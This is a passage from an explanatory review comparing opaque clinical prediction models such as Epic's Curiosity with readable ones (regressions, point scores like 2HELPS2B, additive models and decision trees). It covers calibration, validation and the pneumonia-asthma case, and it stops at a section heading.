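The argument from scale is that encoders keep improving as they learn from more records, so hospitals that insist on readable models may give up more accuracy over time. The main evidence comes from Epic's Curiosity models, which Waxler and colleagues first named CoMET (Cosmos Medical Event Transformer). The 2025 models were trained on 115 billion events from 118 million patients in Cosmos, Epic's pool of de-identified records from 310 health systems. The largest model had 1 billion parameters.

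Curiosity simulates patient timelines. The model takes a patient's record up to the present and generates a possible next event, such as a diagnosis, a drug order, a laboratory result or the passage of time. It adds that event to the record and generates another, until the simulation covers the period of interest. After many repetitions, a program counts the timelines that contain a given outcome. Researchers can use the same timelines to estimate the risks of stroke, readmission and kidney disease without training a model for each.

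Waxler and colleagues tested this on 78 tasks against regressions, boosted trees and transformers, each trained for a single task. For readmission within 30 days, the largest Curiosity model reached an AUROC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best task-specific model. It also outperformed the task-specific models on four of five tasks involving acute episodes of a chronic disease, such as asthma attacks. However, it did worse than the best of them on every diagnosis task for patients treated for high blood fats, and the team could not explain why. For first diagnoses of six diseases in the general population, it had the higher AUROC for only one, but it did better on all six by a measure that gives more weight to the share of flagged patients who are true cases.

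Waxler and colleagues also found that the models improved predictably with size and data. With ten times as much computing power, the best model would be about 3.3 times larger and learn from about 3.3 times as much data. Performance on most tasks was still improving at the largest size.

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 4.3 billion parameters that also covers children and predicts deaths. Its AUROC for readmission rose to 0.799, and its errors in predicting four laboratory values fell by 18 to 46 percent. For first diagnoses, the AUROC rose by no more than 1.9 percent for five diseases and fell by 1.7 percent for asthma. The new model also received richer data, including finer categories for laboratory results, so the team could not tell how much of the improvement came from size. These results therefore support the argument from scale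 less strongly than the 2025 results do.

Waxler and colleagues claim that simulated timelines offer "a unique form of interpretability", because clinicians can read the events that lead up to a predicted outcome. The claim has some merit. If most of the simulated readmissions of the woman with heart failure follow a missed furosemide refill, her doctor learns something useful that a 30 percent risk alone would not reveal. But the timelines don't show which facts in her record led the model to predict this. If her heart failure codes were a mistaken guess, the timelines would look just as plausible.

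Researchers at organisations that contribute to Cosmos have had access to Curiosity since February 2026. In *A Discussion About Curiosity*, Epic also promised them tools for viewing the simulated trajectories. By August, according to Fierce Healthcare, twenty organisations were working to validate the model before its planned release in March 2027. A Yale team had tested it on 3,000 patients who left an emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain, and found that it predicted hospital admission after a return visit better than a conventional model. Nagarathnam and colleagues say that several gaps must be closed before routine clinical use is feasible.

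### Simulated frequencies and real risks

In January 2026, Stanford researchers Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah warned against reading these simulations as forecasts. Shah had helped build CLMBR and later co-wrote the paper on the larger Curiosity model. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains that if a model generates 100 timelines and 60 include a readmission, the estimated risk is 60 percent. The share of such patients who actually return to hospital may be quite different.

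Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but does not solve this problem. If the model gives an event a probability q, the estimate from n simulated timelines has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). For q = 0.6, this is about 5 percentage points with 100 timelines and 0.5 points with 10,000. If only 40 percent of such patients are readmitted, the estimate from 10,000 timelines will still be close to 60 percent.

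Rare events cause a further difficulty. Waxler and colleagues used 60 timelines per patient to predict first diagnoses, so the lowest nonzero risk the model could report was 1 in 60, or 1.7 percent. Every disease in that test affected less than 1.5 percent of patients. If a disease has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in each of a patient's timelines, there is a 74 percent chance that it will appear in none of the 60. The team suspects this is one reason the AUROC results were weak on these tasks.

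Some timelines also reach their length limit before the end of the period. In the readmission test, Nagarathnam and colleagues discarded any timeline that neither contained a readmission nor covered the full 30 days. Suppose that 30 of 100 timelines contain a readmission, 50 reach day 30 without one and 20 stop early. The reported risk would be 30/80, or 37.5 percent, but if the 20 had been completed, the risk could have been anywhere from 30 to 50 percent. They acknowledge that unfinished timelines are more common when a patient has many recorded events. Discarding these timelines therefore probably affects estimates for the sickest patients most.

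The Stanford researchers want developers to report calibration, accuracy for rare and common events, and the share of timelines that fail to finish. They also want models tested on different populations and audited for reliance on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes. Such shortcuts are likely because the recorded future is "not purely biological" (*Medical world models*, 2026). Curiosity simulates what hospitals will record, which depends on their habits as well as the patient's illness.

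These problems don't rule out simulation. Waxler and colleagues found good calibration for the number of visits and admissions in the following year, and Nagarathnam and colleagues checked calibration for deaths. A hospital could also correct a consistent error by comparing simulated frequencies with its own outcomes. But it would have to do this for each outcome it wants to predict, so the claim that one model can answer any question without further work is overstated. Nagarathnam and colleagues also say that their results on past records do not establish calibrated risks for individuals.

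### Trust through testing

The argument from validation doesn't depend on any particular encoder. *Lost in digitalization* (2026), which sets out the argument in order to question it, calls it the "proof is in the pudding" argument. The philosopher Alex John London gave an influential version in 2019, which has four premises:

1. Doctors may responsibly use a treatment whose mechanism nobody understands, once good trials show that it works.
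2. In medicine, the results of such trials are often more reliable than the theories that explain them.
3. Researchers can test an opaque model for a specific task as strictly as they test a treatment.
4. Preferring a less accurate model because it is readable harms patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

London concludes that regulators should demand proof that a model works for a particular task, but should not require the model to be interpretable. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

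The history of medicine supports the first two premises. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood remains poorly understood. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Even *“Just” accuracy?* (2022), which argues against London's conclusion, accepts that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works and that this may not harm their patients.

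London adds that people who can see a readable model's associations may mistake them for causes and act on them. For example, one model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher risk of readmission. A doctor can read that association easily, but it doesn't explain why these patients come back or how to prevent it.

The third premise is the hardest for current models to meet. A randomised trial can show that patients who take a drug do better, but a high AUROC shows only that a model ranks past patients well, not that anyone benefits when a doctor sees the ranking. London recognises this and asks for trials that compare a model with usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. The published tests of CLMBR and Curiosity described above all used past records, so by London's standard they don't yet justify routine use of either model.

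*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends opaque models with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The paper's example is an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, staff can justifiably trust its doses even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of reliability comes from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

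Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency can't justify a doctor's trust in an opaque model. If a second program explains the model's output, perhaps with a heat map, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the explanation is faithful. If the second program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem again.

This argument is strong against post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate method, but weak against a ten-variable regression, because the regression's weights are the calculation itself and need no second program to explain them. Against such models, Durán and Jongsma mostly rely on the claim that making AI interpretable may defeat the purpose of using it. Whether it does depends on how much accuracy would be lost.

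Durán extended the theory in *Beyond transparency* (2025), using the example of an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals. Explaining how the algorithm works might seem to justify believing the label, whereas checking its reliability would show that it can't be trusted. The example shows that readability can't replace testing, but it leaves open whether testing makes readability unnecessary, and a hospital could ask for both.

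### When the validated model changes

A common reply to the argument from validation is that a test covers only the patients, hospitals and period its data came from. A lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital and acts on human biology that changes very slowly. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* (2025) argues that a model's efficacy, by contrast, varies with the data it receives and the conditions in which people use it.

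Durán and Jongsma accept part of this, noting that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Epic, responding to a meta-analysis of its earlier prediction tools, told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that it already advises customers to validate models locally and customise them.

Updates make the problem worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes "update opacity", the difficulty of understanding how a new version of a model differs from the old one. The two Curiosity versions named for February and August 2026 differ in size, training data and how they encode events. A hospital that had validated the first would have to validate the second from scratch.

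Defenders of opaque models can fairly answer that readable models drift too. A regression with fixed weights will also become less accurate if the hospital changes how it codes heart failure. With either kind of model, the hospital has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, and readability helps mainly in tracing the cause of any problem it finds. The objection therefore weakens the analogy with drugs more than it weakens the case for opaque models. One-off approval is not enough for any prediction model, and it is riskiest for models that vendors often retrain.

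### The patient in bed 4

Another reply concerns the individual patient. *Stop comparing spells* (2026) imagines a patient who looks well and has normal vital signs, but whom a model gives a 73 percent probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. Whether the doctor should act depends on why the model raised the alarm. It may have picked up an early change in the vital signs or relied on an accidental pattern in its training data.

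A calibrated model can still mislead this doctor. Suppose 100 patients receive a score of 73 percent and 73 of them develop sepsis. Of the 100, 70 look ill and 63 of those develop sepsis, while 30 look well and 10 of those do. The score is correct for the whole group, but the risk for a patient who looks well is 33 percent. The doctor can see how a patient looks, but the model doesn't have that information, and the validation didn't test the score in combination with it.

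Durán and Jongsma's theory suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* concludes that this doesn't currently settle disagreements between them. One reason, as the example shows, is that average reliability is a poor guide to which of them is right when they disagree. Researchers could study those cases without a readable model. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating the way people and models complement each other as a further indicator of reliability, so that the test covers the team as well as the model. But no study can cover every kind of disagreement. In the example, the decision would be easy if the doctor could see that the alarm rested on a raised heart rate and knew that the patient had just walked back from the bathroom.

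Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable prediction settles what to do. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Two doctors can accept this prediction and both put safety first, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this argument compelling but still see reasons for fear, because being justified in believing a prediction is not the same as being justified in acting on it.

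That gap is widest when a decision goes against a patient's wishes or interests. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires an explanation when a model helps decide who receives scarce care, however accurate the model is. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) considers disputes over ending treatment that doctors believe can't help. It accepts that greater accuracy may outweigh the lack of an explanation, since doctors can give reasons but may predict less well. But it also reports that these disputes often arise because families don't know whether doctors are withdrawing treatment because it can't work or because resources are short. Families given a more accurate survival estimate without reasons still wouldn't know which.

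## The case for readable models: regression, point scores and additive models

Better testing only partly helps a doctor who gets an unexplained sepsis alarm. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for such decisions developers should build models people can read, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards with a second program. She also disputes the common belief that readable models are generally less accurate.

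What makes a model readable depends on the field, so Rudin offers no single definition. A readable model usually has a restricted form. For example, it may use only a few variables, or be constrained so that its predicted risk never falls as age rises. For tables of named facts, she favours short models because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

Rudin prefers interpretable models partly because they are easier to troubleshoot. An opaque model can be wrong without anybody noticing, and adding a separate program to explain it gives the developers a second model to troubleshoot. Rudin's team once worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. Interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were created.

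She also worries about data entry. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff get 1 percent of inputs wrong and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain an error, compared with about 5 percent of forms with five inputs. This argument applies only partly to health records, because software can read most inputs directly from them. But the records contain errors too, such as the guessed diagnosis codes that Bajor and colleagues described. A model with thousands of inputs will take in more of these errors than a model with five, although each may matter less. The shorter model's main advantage is that a doctor can check all five inputs.

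Finally, people often know things that are not in the model. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to allow for this themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them don't know it is left out. A doctor with a readable model can at least see that it leaves out, say, a patient's recent bereavement.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more work. Somebody with medical knowledge has to define the variables, and finding the best short model is a hard computational problem. She thinks a flawed model is worse than this extra work when the stakes are high. She also suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

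### Logistic regression, step by step

Logistic regression adds up evidence on a scale called log-odds. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 20 percent means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of this number. They are zero at a risk of 50 percent, negative below it and positive above it. Because they have no upper or lower limit, a model can keep adding contributions without ever predicting a risk above 100 percent:

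log(p/(1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Suppose a hospital predicts readmission with a regression that starts from a constant of −3 and adds 0.04 for each year of age above 50, 0.9 for heart failure and 0.7 for high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. A 70-year-old man has both heart failure and high creatinine.

| Step | Contribution | Running total | Risk so far | What a clinician can check |
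|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.0 | −3.0 | 5% | Is this plausible for a 50-year-old with neither condition? |
| Age 70 | 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 | −2.2 | 10% | Is the date of birth right? |
| Heart failure | 0.9 | −1.3 | 21% | Did a heart scan confirm the diagnosis? |
| High creatinine | 0.7 | −0.6 | 35% | Was he only dehydrated that day? |

The man's risk is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or 35 percent. If his doctor discovers that the heart failure code was a guess, she can subtract 0.9, which leaves −1.5 and a risk of 18 percent. With a learned representation, someone with access to the encoder could also delete the code and run the model again, but the doctor couldn't see from the patient vector that this code was worth checking.

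The weight of 0.9 for heart failure multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, for every patient. Its effect on the risk depends on the patient's other inputs. Heart failure adds 17 percentage points to this man's risk but only 6 to that of a 50-year-old with normal creatinine, whose risk rises from 5 to 11 percent. A doctor who reads "2.5 times the odds" as "2.5 times the risk" will overestimate the effect in both cases.

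A regression also needs the patient's history reduced to single values, such as the latest creatinine result or the number of admissions. Suttaket, Vardhan and Kok (2024) point out in *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* that this discards information about timing. They extended logistic regression to learn patterns across several visits, such as one abnormal result followed later by another. Each pattern is a chain of states, and the model can skip visits that don't matter. With only two states and no skipping, the model reduces to ordinary logistic regression.

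### Unstable weights and the Table 2 fallacy

Correlated inputs make a regression's weights hard to trust. Suppose the hospital adds furosemide to the model, a drug that most of its heart failure patients take. For a patient with both, weights of 0.9 for heart failure and 0 for furosemide give the same total as 0.45 and 0.45, or 1.4 and −0.5. Only patients with one and not the other provide evidence about which pair is right, and when such patients are rare, a few cases can determine the weights. If the hospital retrains the model a year later, the weights might change from 0.9 and 0 to 1.4 and −0.5, and a reader might conclude that furosemide protects patients. A ridge penalty favours the even split, which makes the weights more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

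This weakens one advantage of named features. If the weight on heart failure drops between two versions of a model, the only reason may be that some of that weight has shifted to a correlated input.

Even a stable weight doesn't necessarily measure the effect of its variable. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes how researchers often list all the estimates from one regression in a single table, which invites readers to interpret them in the same way. In the invented model, heart failure can damage the kidneys and so raise creatinine. Because creatinine has its own weight, the 0.9 for heart failure leaves out any harm that heart failure does through the kidneys. The 0.7 for creatinine has a different meaning because the model adjusts for heart failure, a possible common cause of high creatinine and readmission.

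A single regression adjusts every variable for all the others, whether or not this is appropriate. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026) explains that adjusting for a confounder, a common cause, is correct, but adjusting for a step on the causal path hides part of the effect. Adjusting for a shared consequence can create an association where there was none. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025) advises researchers who study one treatment not to report the other variables' weights.

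The model's predictions can still be correct. It predicts an 18 percent risk for a similar patient without heart failure, so the doctor can use that number if the man turns out not to have the condition. But she would be wrong to expect that treating his heart failure successfully would lower his risk from 35 to 18 percent. Being able to read the number easily doesn't protect her from this mistake and may encourage it.

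### Point scores

A point score is a regression simple enough to use without a computer. Each of its few items is worth a small whole number of points, and a table converts the total into a risk. CHADS2, the stroke score, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke or brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. If the invented woman of 67 with diabetes and heart failure also had atrial fibrillation, she would score 2, which corresponds to a stroke risk of 4.0 percent. A patient with every item scores 6, which corresponds to a risk of 18.2 percent.

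A panel of experts chose the items and points of CHADS2. Other developers fit a regression and round its weights, which can badly distort the model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a regression with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the last three items disappear. Their weights added up to 0.85, enough to multiply a patient's odds by 2.3.

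In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), Ustun and Rudin instead search directly for the best whole-number score. Their method, RiskSLIM, looks for the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of items with nonzero weight)

Here n is the number of patients, sᵢ is the total for patient i, including the constant, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part is the logistic loss, which ordinary logistic regression also minimises. For the man with a total of −0.6, it is 1.04 if he is readmitted and 0.44 if he isn't, so the loss is higher when the model is wrong. The second part adds a fixed penalty, C₀, for each item, so an item is included only if it reduces the average loss by at least C₀. Every weight must be a whole number within a set range, such as −5 to 5.

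A hospital can add its own requirements. It might limit the score to between five and ten items, require it to include high blood pressure if it includes sex, or limit how much the share of flagged patients may differ between two groups.

With 20 candidate items and 11 possible weights for each, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible scores, so RiskSLIM rules out whole regions of them at a time. It approximates the curved loss from below with flat surfaces, which gives a limit on how good any score in a region can be. If that limit is worse than the best score found so far, the program discards the region. When no remaining region could contain a better score, the program has a certificate of optimality, a proof that no other score under the same constraints has a lower value of the formula on the training data. If the score still performs badly, the developers know the search wasn't at fault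 and can consider relaxing their constraints.

The search can be slow. On one artificial dataset with 50,000 records and 20 items, it took 234 minutes to find the best score. FasterRisk takes minutes even on larger problems, but it approximates the search for the best items and so gives up the certificate. It works in three steps:

1. It builds a short regression with ordinary decimal weights, adding one item at a time and keeping the ten best versions at each stage.
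2. It swaps single items for others to collect many different regressions that fit almost as well.
3. It multiplies each regression's weights by up to 20 different numbers, rounds the results to whole numbers and keeps the best version.

The multiplier reduces the rounding problem. Multiplying the six weights above by 3 and rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so five items keep nonzero points instead of three. To produce the table of risks, FasterRisk divides each total by 3 before applying the S-shaped curve, and the user still sees only small whole numbers. FasterRisk also rounds the weights one at a time, choosing each rounding to limit the harm to the whole model.

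The collection from the second step shows that many different readable models can fit the same data. Liu and colleagues present two scores for the chance that a breast lesion is malignant, with AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test patients. Both add 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiky margin and 3 for an age of at least 60, and subtract 5 for a sharply defined margin. The first also subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, whereas the second adds 1 point for an age of at least 45. A 50-year-old with an oval lesion whose margin is neither spiky nor sharply defined has a predicted risk of 22.8 percent on the first score and 34.6 percent on the second.

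Liu and colleagues see this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the score that best matches their knowledge. A radiologist might reasonably prefer the one that includes the oval shape. But the 50-year-old's estimated risk then depends partly on that preference, and a hospital that publishes only the chosen score does not tell her that an equally good score gives a different estimate.

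### A seizure score in hospital use

RiskSLIM produced a score that hospitals now use to decide how long to record a patient's brain activity. Some very ill patients have seizures without visible movement, so doctors monitor them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), often for days. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) fitted the score to 5,427 recordings from three US hospitals and limited it to six items.

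The result, 2HELPS2B, gives one point for any earlier seizure and two for brief bursts of rhythmic activity in the EEG. Four other EEG findings count for one point each: isolated epileptic discharges, certain repeating patterns on one or both sides of the brain, repetition faster than twice a second, and sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern. The published risks follow from the formula log-odds = points − 3, so a neurologist can memorize the whole model.

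In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (2020), Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres.

| Score | Predicted risk | Had a seizure, original data | Had a seizure, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% or higher | 84% or higher | 93% |

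2HELPS2B is well calibrated, although it underestimates the risk of patients with 2 points in both groups. Its AUROC was 0.819 in the original data and 0.804 in the new patients. In the original data, a regression that the team simplified by conventional rounding ranked patients about equally well, at 0.821, but its average calibration error was 8.9 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for 2HELPS2B. A regression with 21 variables and no rounding reached an AUROC of 0.837, about 0.018 higher than the six-item score.

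The new patients' results also supported a simple rule based on the first hour of recording. Monitoring can stop after that hour for patients with 0 points, but should last 12 hours for those with 1 point and at least 24 hours for everyone else.

Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, put this rule into practice at the University of Texas Medical Branch. In January 2025 they added a template to the hospital's Epic record software so each EEG report would include the score, the seizure risk and the recommended length of monitoring. Average monitoring time for patients with 2 points or fewer fell by 22.5 percent, and none of these 101 patients had a recorded seizure.

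That last result is reassuring but raises a question about calibration. With 16 patients at 0 points, 47 at 1 and 38 at 2, the published risks imply about 17 seizures. Either the score overestimates the risk at this hospital, or the shorter monitoring missed some seizures. The team acknowledges that it can't rule out seizures without visible signs after monitoring ended. Doctors also monitored patients with 0 points for 16.4 hours on average, instead of the recommended one hour. Many of the low-risk patients with the longest recordings had suffered a cardiac arrest, and Valaparla and colleagues suggest that their doctors wanted the EEG to help predict recovery, a purpose the score does not cover. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026), a study of critically ill patients, cautions that such measures still need careful validation for predicting recovery.

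The readable score also depends on much expert work that isn't visible in its six items. Struck's team chose the candidate variables from patterns already linked to seizures, merged those that carried similar risks and seldom occurred together, and tried frequency cut-offs at every half hertz before settling on 2 hertz. The people who entered the data had to pass an exam in naming EEG patterns. Another of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a different score by hand before he turned to RiskSLIM. An encoder needs less of this work because it learns from the raw codes.

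### Additive models and their curves

Point scores and ordinary regressions are crude about quantities such as age. The invented regression adds 0.04 for every year, whether the patient is turning 51 or 91. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The function f₁ might be a curve for age and f₂ a curve for temperature. The model evaluates each curve at the patient's value and adds the results, so a doctor can still see how much each input contributed. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

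Caruana, Lou and colleagues used such a model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) to predict death from pneumonia in 14,199 patients. The curve for age, measured in log-odds, stays flat at about −0.27 until 50, then rises slowly to 0 at around 70, 0.20 at 82 and 0.35 at 86. Going from 50 to 86 therefore multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9, with most of the increase after 66. Temperature hardly matters between 36 and 40 degrees Celsius, but a fever above 41.5 degrees adds at least 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 or more.

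The team built the curves from many small decision trees, each using a single input. They repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and plotted the variation as error bars. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not shift the average score.

An additive model can't represent combinations, such as a disease that is more dangerous in the young. The pairwise extension, called GA²M, adds terms that depend on two inputs at once:

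log(p/(1 − p)) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The training program first fits the single curves and then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors. A reader can view each pair as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the contribution to risk. The pneumonia model used 46 single terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of the pairs showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest adults.

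The curves also revealed a fault in the data. The heart rate curve was high at both ends and oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the team found that the dataset had no recorded values in that range. Somebody had treated these patients as normal and entered their heart rates as zero, which accounted for 91 percent of the dataset. If a hospital had given the model a real heart rate of 80, the prediction would have relied on a part of the curve with no data behind it.

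### Pneumonia and asthma

The pneumonia data came from a large project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another team in the project was testing a program that learned readable rules. One of the rules it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that didn't account for this care might have recommended treating them at home.

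The researchers concluded that the neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without these patients. They could also have tested a network by switching asthma on and off for the same patient, but they had no reason to do so until they saw the rule, and they didn't know what else to test for. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it was less accurate than the networks. The regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

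About twenty years later, the GA²M found the pattern again. Caruana and colleagues could see it in the graph for asthma and either delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The original project had not noticed either pattern, and Caruana's team suspects that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The GA²M's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, so its readability did not come at the expense of accuracy. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary, describes it as equal to the best of the old neural networks.

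The asthma case is evidence against relying on validation alone to justify an opaque model. The asthma pattern would have improved the model's score in a test on past patients from the same hospitals, because asthmatic patients in the test data also survived more often. A trial might have revealed the danger, but only after some of these patients had been sent home based on the model's predictions. Someone with medical knowledge who could read the model could see the danger before any patient was harmed.

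Editing has limits, though. The data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care, so the team can't tell from them how high the redrawn line should be. Setting the term to zero still wrongly treats asthma as harmless. If the team retrained the model without asthma, correlated inputs such as wheezing and chronic lung disease might take over part of the pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining graphs can change when someone adds or removes an input, and that none of them shows causes. An expert also has to notice the problem. Asthma stood out because doctors know it is dangerous in pneumonia, but a less familiar error could go unnoticed even in a readable graph.

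### Models with thousands of terms

A doctor could look through all 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA²M to predict readmission within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. It had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to review, so the team sorted them for each patient by how much they raised the risk of readmission.

One patient had a predicted risk of 93 percent. The top four terms were the number of hospital stays ever (40), in the past year (19), in the past six months (10) and in the past three months (4). Together they added 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. The next two were large amounts of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. A doctor would find this list useful.

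But the first four terms overlap heavily, since a hospital stay last month counts in all of them, so how the model divides the credit among them is partly arbitrary, as it was for heart failure and furosemide. The top six terms also explain less than a third of the difference in log-odds between this patient and one at the average risk of 9 percent. Many smaller terms further down the list account for the rest. Caruana and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for a given patient. That is far fewer than the model's 4,456, but still more than a doctor will read before a discharge.

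## Decision trees and rule lists

The additive model for readmission may need up to 100 terms to explain one patient's risk. A decision tree makes its prediction with a few yes-or-no questions, so a doctor can follow a single path instead of adding up terms. A rule list arranges such questions in a single sequence.

### Growing a tree

A program grows a tree by dividing patients into groups, one question at a time. It looks for questions that separate patients who had the outcome from those who didn't. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

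1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the share of the group who had the outcome. The impurity is 0 if all the patients had the same outcome and 0.5 if they were evenly divided. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients died, and that the program tries a split on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 20 | 0.32 |
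| Raised lactate | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| Normal lactate | 70 | 5 | 0.133 |

The impurity after the split, weighted by group size, is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.133 = 0.243, down from 0.32. The program calculates this for every question, including every possible cut-off for age or blood pressure, and keeps the question that gives the lowest impurity. It then repeats the process within each group until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit. The final groups are called leaves, and the predicted risk in each leaf is the share of its training patients who died.

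Counting errors would miss the value of this split, although it may seem a more natural measure than impurity. Before the split, the best guess is that everyone survives, which is wrong for 20 patients. After it, the best guesses are still wrong for 20 patients, 15 with raised lactate and 5 with normal lactate, even though the split has separated a risk of 50 percent from one of 7 percent. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) compared methods on 109 datasets and found that trees grown one question at a time were significantly more accurate with Gini impurity than with error counts.

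### A path of tests

Suppose the program next splits the raised-lactate group by age, and finds 13 deaths among the 15 patients over 75 and 2 among the 15 younger ones. An 80-year-old with raised lactate would then have a predicted risk of death of 87 percent, and his doctor could check the two facts behind that prediction, his lactate and his age.

Clinicians are familiar with the format of decision trees and rule lists. *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* describes clinical algorithms as stepwise procedures that people can easily carry out themselves, often drawn as flowcharts or decision trees. In interviews for *Developing evidence-based clinical practice guidelines in hospitals*, clinicians in five countries often asked for a logical, step-by-step progression and found flowcharts useful.

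The shared format also makes it easy to compare a learned tree with a guideline. *Using data mining techniques to explore physicians' therapeutic decisions* describes a tree learned from doctors' prescriptions for type 2 diabetes. The doctors' cut-offs for haemoglobin A1c were 8.4, 9.6 and 10.3 percent, while the guidelines used 6, 6.5 and 8 percent.

The resemblance between a learned tree and a clinical guideline can mislead. A guideline recommends what to do, ideally based on evidence about treatments, whereas a learned tree contains whichever questions best separated past patients. Many of the interviewed clinicians said a flowchart alone was not enough and that they also wanted the reasoning and the original papers, which a learned tree lacks. In the pneumonia project, the misleading pattern that asthma lowers the risk of death was itself a readable rule.

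### Searching for the best small tree

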